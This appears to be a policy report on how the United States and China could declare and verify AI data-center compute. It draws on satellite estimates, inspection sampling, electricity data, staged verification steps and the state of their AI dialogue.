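The open data are incomplete, and researchers can misread them. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that its dataset covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. When Epoch first analyzed a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

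The most important gap in public information is who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a given site is often secret. A foreign analyst can track the construction of a data center in Texas month by month and still not know whether its chips are training a model.

### What outsiders can see in China

Researchers can also use satellite images to study data centers in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a detailed study published in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data center near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The researchers dated each building's opening by its structural completion and by colored blurs on the cooling fans, which show that the fans are turning. For a fourth building, they relied on a local government notice that it had passed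 its completion checks around September 23.

According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch used the cooling equipment to calculate a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, one of which is not yet operating. It compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). The three figures are close enough to give a fair idea of the site's size.

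Epoch's estimate of the chips inside the buildings is weaker. It inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones from Huawei's sales and the time it normally takes to install chips. It also assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If the racks were full, the buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. So even this independent estimate depends partly on a figure reported in China, and rack figures are among the less reliable figures from Chinese operators.

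It can also be unclear who owns a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site, also in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. Similar doubts about American sites are usually only about who uses them.

Official statistics rarely give figures for individual sites. Trivium China (2026) gave 277 EFLOPS for all of Inner Mongolia in May, and Global Times later reported 363 EFLOPS for August. Epoch's two sites total about 200 EFLOPS, more than half of the August figure. If outsiders identified a few more sites, they could trace most of the province's reported capacity to specific locations.

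Press reports are useful, but their sources are often anonymous. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips for inference at its own data center in Inner Mongolia. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes a plan, so an analyst would still need images to see how much DeepSeek builds.

Procurement notices and company accounts provide some of the missing detail. C4ADS used government records to find purchases of restricted Nvidia chips as recently as January 2026, and listed companies such as Tencent publish their capital spending. But since about 2022, foreign users have lost access to parts of the financial database Wind and of company registry services such as Qichacha. These services helped analysts link obscure subsidiaries to their parent companies. Richardson and colleagues warn that some governments deliberately underreport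 sensitive computing projects, and say their own dataset has gaps, particularly for China.

### How wide the error ranges are

Published estimates allow a rough comparison of the two countries. The last column shows the top of each range divided by the bottom, so a larger number means more uncertainty.

| Estimate | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own TPU chips (Epoch AI) | Almost 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million | 1.5 |
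| China's legal imports (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chips smuggled into China (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 7.0 |
| All compute available to China, including rentals abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

Outsiders can estimate China's legal chip imports about as precisely as Google's chips, and both estimates draw on the accounts of listed companies. The uncertainty about China comes mainly from channels without such accounts, above all smuggling and cloud rental. Many of the rented chips belong to American companies, so part of the uncertainty about rental concerns American-owned compute. The table has no row for the United States as a whole because Epoch publishes its figures by company.

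A second calculation by ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, but the match isn't strong confirmation because the result depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. The calculation estimates that the work Chinese AI services do requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that 20 percent of the country's chips are running at any moment. The writer considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. At 10 percent the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million.

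The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts the compute available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews. Some of the difference from ChinaTalk's figure must be growth, because ChinaTalk finished its count by April. But the estimates differ so much that a declaration by China of either 3 or 4 million would look believable.

Chinese and American compute differ less in visibility at the level of single sites. Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At Horinger, that range is about 121 to 238 megawatts, or 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the same chips. If China declared 60,000 H100-equivalents there but had 81,000, satellites could not reveal the difference. The undeclared 21,000 could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 60 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

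American sites are easier to cross-check but much larger. Epoch puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at just over 1 million H100-equivalents. A 10 percent error in that estimate would be larger than the total compute at Horinger.

### A declaration of every site above 10 megawatts

Suppose the two governments agree to declare every data center with at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment. This is a natural first step, because satellite detection works best above that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed some smaller ones. They caution that the threshold rests on that single analysis.

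China could compile its list faster. A 10-megawatt data center is equivalent to 4,000 standard racks, 40 times the size at which it must enter MIIT's register. China officially classes data centers as "large" from 3,000 racks, or 7.5 megawatts, and Hanso counts 633 large and very large ones in 2023. The list would have several hundred entries, and officials already have most of them. In 2025 Shanghai gave companies a week or less to answer each of two national surveys, so a first national list within a month or two seems realistic.

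Washington would first need a legal basis for requiring owners to report their compute. Executive Order 14110 was revoked almost 15 months after it was issued, before any reporting rule was final. A new order to the largest owners could identify most of the capacity within weeks, if they didn't sue. The remaining sites belong to many smaller cloud companies, landlords and research institutions, and a complete list could easily take a year. Officials would also have to decide whether to include cryptocurrency mines, which use as much power as AI clusters but run different chips.

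The American list would be easier to check. A Chinese analyst could compare it with Epoch's free dataset, then look for air permits and utility filings in counties where the list seemed incomplete. An American analyst checking the Chinese list would have satellite images, local notices and whatever intelligence agencies could add. Analysts can recognize a data center in an image more easily than they can work out which part of a large country to photograph. Chinese substations are often enclosed in ordinary rectangular buildings, which hides one of the signs analysts look for.

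| | China's declaration | The United States' declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | MIIT register, energy inspections | No federal list |
| Time to a first full list | Perhaps one or two months | Most capacity in weeks, the full list perhaps a year |
| How the other side would look for missing sites | Satellites, local notices, intelligence | The same, plus permits, utility filings and open datasets |
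| Largest undeclared site allowed | About 4,800 H100-equivalents | About 12,000 H100-equivalents |

American owners could keep roughly two and a half times as much compute as Chinese owners below the same power threshold, a problem that negotiators might not expect. As the last row of the table shows, Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis that Epoch ranks first by computing power, has about 1,180. In 60 days, the undeclared American site could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations and the Chinese one about 1 × 10^25.

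China would have good reason to ask for a threshold in H100-equivalents instead. That would be fairer, but other parties can estimate a site's power by satellite much better than they can identify its chips, so they would find it harder to tell whether a site near the threshold should have been on the list. A lower power threshold for the more efficient American chips would avoid this problem, but the rules would look unequal as written.

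Missing entries would also be hard to interpret, and China's would look worse because its records are better. If Beijing found an undeclared American site, the most likely explanation would be that Washington had not known about it, though Beijing could not be sure. Washington would suspect deception sooner if it found an undeclared Chinese site of the same size, because the Chinese government is supposed to have a register.

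### What each government would fear

The American worry is that China could coordinate a false declaration. Two of the methods Koopmanschap and Barten consider for finding hidden sites need the suspected country's help. Monitoring electricity use requires the utility's cooperation, and flying over a site requires permission to enter the country's airspace. In China, utilities are mostly state-owned and the state controls the airspace, so American officials could end up comparing one set of Chinese government records with another.

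To hide a large commercial cluster, the US government would usually need a private owner, a utility, contractors and a county permit office to keep quiet. This makes concealment riskier, though not impossible. Defense and intelligence agencies already run classified facilities, and a generator permit would not show what a data center's computers are used for.

China's worry is that it would give up new information in exchange for a list of American data centers that it could mostly compile without a treaty. Beijing doesn't know what OpenAI, Google or the US military does with the chips, and permits and company accounts don't show that.

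Inspections could also help Washington tighten export controls. This fear has some basis, because Americans already use estimates of Chinese compute for that purpose. ChinaTalk presents its estimate as a way to judge how well the controls work and argues for mechanisms to monitor "our adversary". The Institute for Progress used its figures to urge tighter limits on cloud rental, chip sales and smuggling. An inspector who recorded chip models and serial numbers at a Chinese site would produce much better data for the same purpose.

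Fear of military targeting is a stronger reason to withhold some data than other data. Epoch has already published the locations of Horinger's buildings, cooling units and generators, so hiding the site's existence would protect very little. Inspectors would also learn the internal layout, the network connections and perhaps the site's weak points. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their draft agreement could leak sensitive information, and they count this among its drawbacks.

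### Ways to even the balance

The draft by Scher and colleagues aims to reduce the need for trust by supporting each side's own checks. The United States and China would both gather information independently as well as relying on the agreement's technical body, and either could use challenge inspections to follow up a suspicion. Independent information gathering would help China less than it seems to, because China can also see in the United States much of what the United States can observe from outside China. The new information for China would come from the inspections.

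Each government could also improve its weak cell in the two-by-two table before any agreement. Congress could require owners of large clusters to report sites and chip counts to a federal agency, which would make an American declaration faster and more complete. China could publish the generator capacity, building dates and operator's name for each hub, details that American counties often publish. Shanghai's list of 94 facilities shows that at least one Chinese city is willing to release some of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis keeps its satellite-based model for paying clients, so open records would matter most to governments and researchers who can't buy or can't trust such a product.

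The agreement could address the fear about export controls by barring governments from using inspection data against a chip's seller or buyer. Inspectors could compare serial numbers on site and report only whether any had appeared twice. Washington would find this hard to accept because it would have to leave evidence of smuggling unused, and Beijing might not believe that American inspectors would disregard what they had read.

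The most direct exchange would trade Chinese site data for American information about how compute is used. China would open its register and admit inspectors to count chips, while American companies would let inspectors verify declared training runs at their largest sites. Each side would gain information it can't currently see, but would have to reveal what it most wants to protect. The American side of the exchange would also depend on companies whose code and training data are worth far more to a competitor than a list of their sites.

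## How outsiders could test a Chinese declaration

If China offered its register of data centers as a declaration, other governments could visit each listed site to check whether it matched its entry. They would need other methods to learn whether any sites were missing from the list.

### A sample entry: the Zhengzhou core node

The core node of the national supercomputing internet, in Zhengzhou, would be an easy entry to test first. Officials have publicized it, and its chips are Chinese, so its owner has no smuggled hardware to hide. Wu describes a single pool "at the 100,000-card level". Global Times (2026), relaying the Securities Times, reports that the node can provide more than 100,000 cards to outside users. The actual total could differ, since "level" suggests rounding and the operator may reserve some cards for its own use. A pool can also span several buildings. A declaration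 would have to give an address, a card model and an exact count on a stated date.

Neither report gives the accelerator model or the site's power draw. The calculations below therefore assume that each accelerator peaks at 1 PFLOPS and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's site at Horinger imply about 1.5 kilowatts per chip before cooling, so 1.4 may be low for Chinese hardware.

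On these assumptions, 100,000 accelerators would draw 140 megawatts.

| Check | What inspectors should find | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 20,000 square meters of machine halls, with large cooling equipment | Anything from about 71,000 to 140,000 accelerators could fit the images |
| Power supply | Transformers rated for at least 140 megawatts | Some capacity may be for future machines |
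| Cooling | Equipment that can remove somewhat less than 140 megawatts of heat | Some of this may be spare too |
| Electricity meter | Up to 102 million kilowatt-hours a month | A low reading could mean missing chips or idle ones |
| On-site count | 100,000 cards of the declared model | The owner could add or remove cards after the visit |

The floor area is scaled up from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of roughly 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The range for satellite images uses the margin of error Epoch expects for most of its power estimates, a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

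Inspectors can detect a count that is too low more easily than one that is too high from power and cooling equipment, as with the monthly readings in Chinese energy inspections. If the site had equipment for 300 megawatts instead of 140, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the extra 160 were for. Zhengzhou also combines AI machines with ordinary supercomputing. If the ordinary processors drew 20 of the 140 megawatts, the rest would be enough for only about 86,000 accelerators.

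An on-site count would settle most of this. At eight cards per server, 100,000 cards would fill 12,500 servers. Inspectors could count the servers in a few days, then open some at random to check the cards. If 1 percent of the servers were empty or held the wrong cards, inspectors who opened 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. They could also have the operator run a test program on the chosen servers, with outside connections cut, to check that the cards work and reach the declared speed.

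### Random inspections of declared sites

Inspectors could not examine every data center this closely, but they could choose sites at random. Suppose China declares 500 sites, ten of the entries are false, and inspectors visit 50. The probability that they miss all ten is the number of ways to choose 50 sites from the 490 honest ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 50 from all 500:

C(490, 50) / C(500, 50) ≈ 0.35.

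The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore about 65 percent. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of visits, and how much lower it is if only one entry is false.

| Sites inspected | Chance of catching at least one of ten false entries | Chance of catching a single false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 25 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 20% |
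| 130 | 95% | 26% |
| 250 | 99.9% | 50% |

Going from 50 visits to 100 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of catching at least one false entry, but the next 30 visits add only about five. If inspectors drew a new sample of 50 each year and the same ten entries stayed false, that chance would reach 96 percent after three years. This could deter a government that expected the agreement to last, but it would be too slow if the main concern was a single forbidden training run.

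The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognize a false entry when they visit. If they recognized only 80 percent of them, 50 visits would give a 57 percent chance instead of 65. It also assumes that the inspectors choose the sites and arrive before anyone can move chips in or out.

The right-hand column matters more if one site holds much of the undeclared compute, and purely random selection would then be a poor choice. MIIT counted 52 AI facilities with at least 10,000 cards each in mid-2026, so inspectors could visit all of them with about as much effort as visiting a random sample of 50. They could then sample the smaller sites.

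Cost is unlikely to rule out inspections. Baker roughly estimates that, for rules covering only compute-intensive AI development in data centers, the direct costs of inspection would be similar to or lower than those that states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation.

Inspectors who choose sites from China's list will never visit one that was left off, however many they inspect. A government that wanted to hide a large cluster would therefore do better to omit it than to falsify its entry.

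### What electricity totals can reveal

Every large cluster needs electricity, so other governments might look for undeclared sites by comparing China's declared compute with its electricity use. If each accelerator provides 1 PFLOPS and draws 1.4 kilowatts, MIIT's figure of 2,592 EFLOPS corresponds to about 2.6 million accelerators drawing 3.6 gigawatts. Running all year, they would use about 32 terawatt-hours.

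Suppose China also has a hidden cluster of 100 EFLOPS, as large as the sample entry for Zhengzhou. It would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. In 中国电子报, Cao Xueqin of the Chinese Institute of Electronics puts the electricity use of all Chinese computing facilities at 170 terawatt-hours in 2025. The hidden cluster's use would equal about 0.7 percent of that.

No one could detect a hidden cluster that uses 0.7 percent of a total this uncertain. At 1 kilowatt per accelerator, the declared 2,592 EFLOPS would use 23 terawatt-hours instead of 32. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing speed, they would use about 47, not counting cooling. The uncertainty about chip efficiency alone is about 20 times the hidden cluster's consumption. Most of the 170 terawatt-hours also goes to ordinary servers and storage, and Cao reports that the total grew by more than 10 percent a year on average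 from 2021 to 2025. Growth of 10 percent would add 17 terawatt-hours in a year, enough for about 14 such clusters.

The official categories don't match either. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, the National Energy Administration reported that internet data services used 89.2 terawatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, 40.8 percent more than a year earlier. That implies a pace of about 76 terawatt-hours a year in 2025, less than half of Cao's figure. Telecom operators' data centers and companies' own server rooms may be counted under other industries, but IT之家 does not explain what the category covers. The gap between the two figures is more than 90 terawatt-hours, most of which probably comes from differing definitions.

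Local figures are more useful. IT之家 also reports that data centers in Gui'an, the cluster in Guizhou province, used 3.37 terawatt-hours in the same ten months. A hidden 100 EFLOPS there would have used about 1 terawatt-hour, or 30 percent of the district's total. But Gui'an's consumption rose by 41 percent in a year, also about 1 terawatt-hour, so an analyst with only the district total might mistake the hidden capacity for ordinary growth.

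Electricity readings from a single site would give officials much less room to hide anything. If the owner of the Zhengzhou node secretly added 20,000 accelerators, the new chips would draw 28 megawatts. That is 0.14 percent of the electricity used for computing nationally, but it would raise the site's consumption by 20 percent if the other chips were running as usual. Inspectors could then ask to see the new equipment.

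Some of these readings already exist. Cao writes that some Chinese computing facilities have precise digital systems for measuring energy use and carbon emissions. A new program for "zero-carbon" computing facilities also assesses what share of their electricity physically comes from non-fossil sources. Inspectors would need to count every source of electricity, because official policy favors direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centers, and a grid company's bill might not cover that power.

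Site readings could also help find undeclared sites if China gave inspectors the records of all large electricity users, not just declared data centers. Inspectors could look for customers with a high, steady load that are missing from the register. They would then have to rule out other kinds of sites, since Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants can have similar loads. Because Chinese authorities would supply the records, this method would be better at finding sites that a company hid from the government than sites that the government itself hid.

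### Finding sites that are not on the list

Without China's help, other governments would depend heavily on satellites, which reveal large sites by their cooling equipment. That clue disappears as sites get smaller. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mainly very large buildings |
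| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

Cooling towers are rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore suspicious. But 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container and need no distinctive equipment outside.

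A 100 EFLOPS cluster in one place would be difficult to conceal because it would draw 140 megawatts, far more than the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect. But its owner could divide it among 100 buildings that look like ordinary commercial property, with 1,000 accelerators in each. Training one model across so many sites would be harder, but the accelerators could still easily be used to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

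Other governments could also test China's declaration against the data centers they already know about. Suppose they independently locate 60 Chinese data centers and keep their list secret until China files its declaration. China declares 500 sites, including 54 of the 60, or 90 percent. If the declaration covers the same share of the sites they have not found, the true total is about 556, and roughly 56 sites are missing from the declaration.

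This test works for honest mistakes but not for concealment. A government that wants to cheat will declare the sites it expects satellites to detect and leave out the ones it has hidden well. A match of 60 out of 60 would show only that China had guessed which sites others knew about. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods for this kind of reason, since states need checks that work even against a party determined to hide a violation.

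Chip sales set an upper limit on what could be hidden, but the limit is very high. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of the world's AI chips to an owner, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten sites the size of Zhengzhou. They also argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start. In China, this would require access to the companies that make and package Huawei's chips as well as to data centers.

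Testing a declaration would eventually require someone to visit suspicious buildings. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors investigate suspect sites after receiving voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. They do this far more often in countries whose agreements make such visits politically easy. A compute agreement would need to do the same, because China could otherwise turn each request for a visit into a diplomatic dispute.

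### Four steps, from totals to monitoring

Governments could accept all of this in stages. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones. A compute agreement could go through four steps, with the United States taking the same measures as China at each one.

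The governments could begin by exchanging national totals. China already publishes one, so it would give up little. Its total would be more useful with a breakdown by province and type of chip, a counting date and a stated numerical precision. Providing these details would test whether MIIT and the NDA can agree on a number, but it would not prove the total, because outside estimates of China's stock have very wide ranges.

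The next step would be to exchange lists of sites above 10 megawatts. Other governments could then compare China's list with satellite images and the sites they had already found. The lists would not need to include chip counts at first, which would make them easier to approve under Chinese secrecy rules.

A pilot visit would test whether the records match the machines. Zhengzhou would be a good place to practice counting cards and reading meters, but China would presumably prepare any site it offered, so a visit there would be a poor test of the register as a whole. Visitors should also choose at least one site from the register themselves, preferably a private one. An American site should receive Chinese visitors on the same terms.

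The last and most intrusive step would be continuous monitoring, beginning with sealed power meters and later adding network taps. It is the only one of the four steps that could show what the chips do between inspectors' visits. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch off any machines the measurements leave in doubt, and that inspectors check that they stay off. A large site makes this easier, because the operator can cut the power to all the chips from one place.

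The results of each step would also help decide between the three views of China's system:

| Step | Result that favors a head start | Result that favors domestic control | Result that favors "too patchy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of totals | One reconciled total, with a breakdown, within weeks | Officials withhold breakdowns they already have | Agencies give different totals and can't explain why |
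| Site lists | Nearly all the sites that outsiders know are listed | The missing sites are mostly military or use foreign chips | The missing sites are scattered and mostly small |
| Pilot visits | Counts match at sites the visitors chose | China opens only sites it has selected | Records are often wrong, in both directions |
| Continuous monitoring | Readings match declared use for months | China refuses outside equipment or interrupts it at key times | Readings have frequent gaps with no clear pattern |

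None of these results would be conclusive. A government can blame deliberate omissions on poor records, and the early steps may not reveal the difference. The pilot visits would distinguish the two better, because careless officials should make errors in both directions, while officials who want to hide compute would report too few chips more often than too many.

### Whether Washington and Beijing have discussed compute data

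The two governments have held at least one official dialogue on AI, but published accounts of it do not mention compute data. On September 24, 2026, China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held the first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, according to CCTV News. 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* quotes Bessent on the main subjects: an emergency hotline and protocols for risks such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

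This meeting took place just before the Washington summit at which Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical descriptions of the dialogue's purpose, which mention only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Both governments promised another round by the end of November, and UDN reported that officials had scheduled it for November 27.

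Previews of the November talks also do not mention compute data. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, lists three subjects: common categories of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Officials could still have raised compute in private, but they have not announced it as a subject.

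The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 produced nothing that inspectors could check. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included their understanding on military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control.

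On November 16, the US Commerce Department announced new trade restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. These restrictions give Beijing another reason to fear that Washington would use chip data to enforce export controls.

The incident channel is probably the closest the current talks come to verification. 玉渊谭天 wants the two governments to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. They would have to answer the same questions about a register of data centers. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Exchanging totals would not require a treaty, so it is the step the dialogue could most easily take up.
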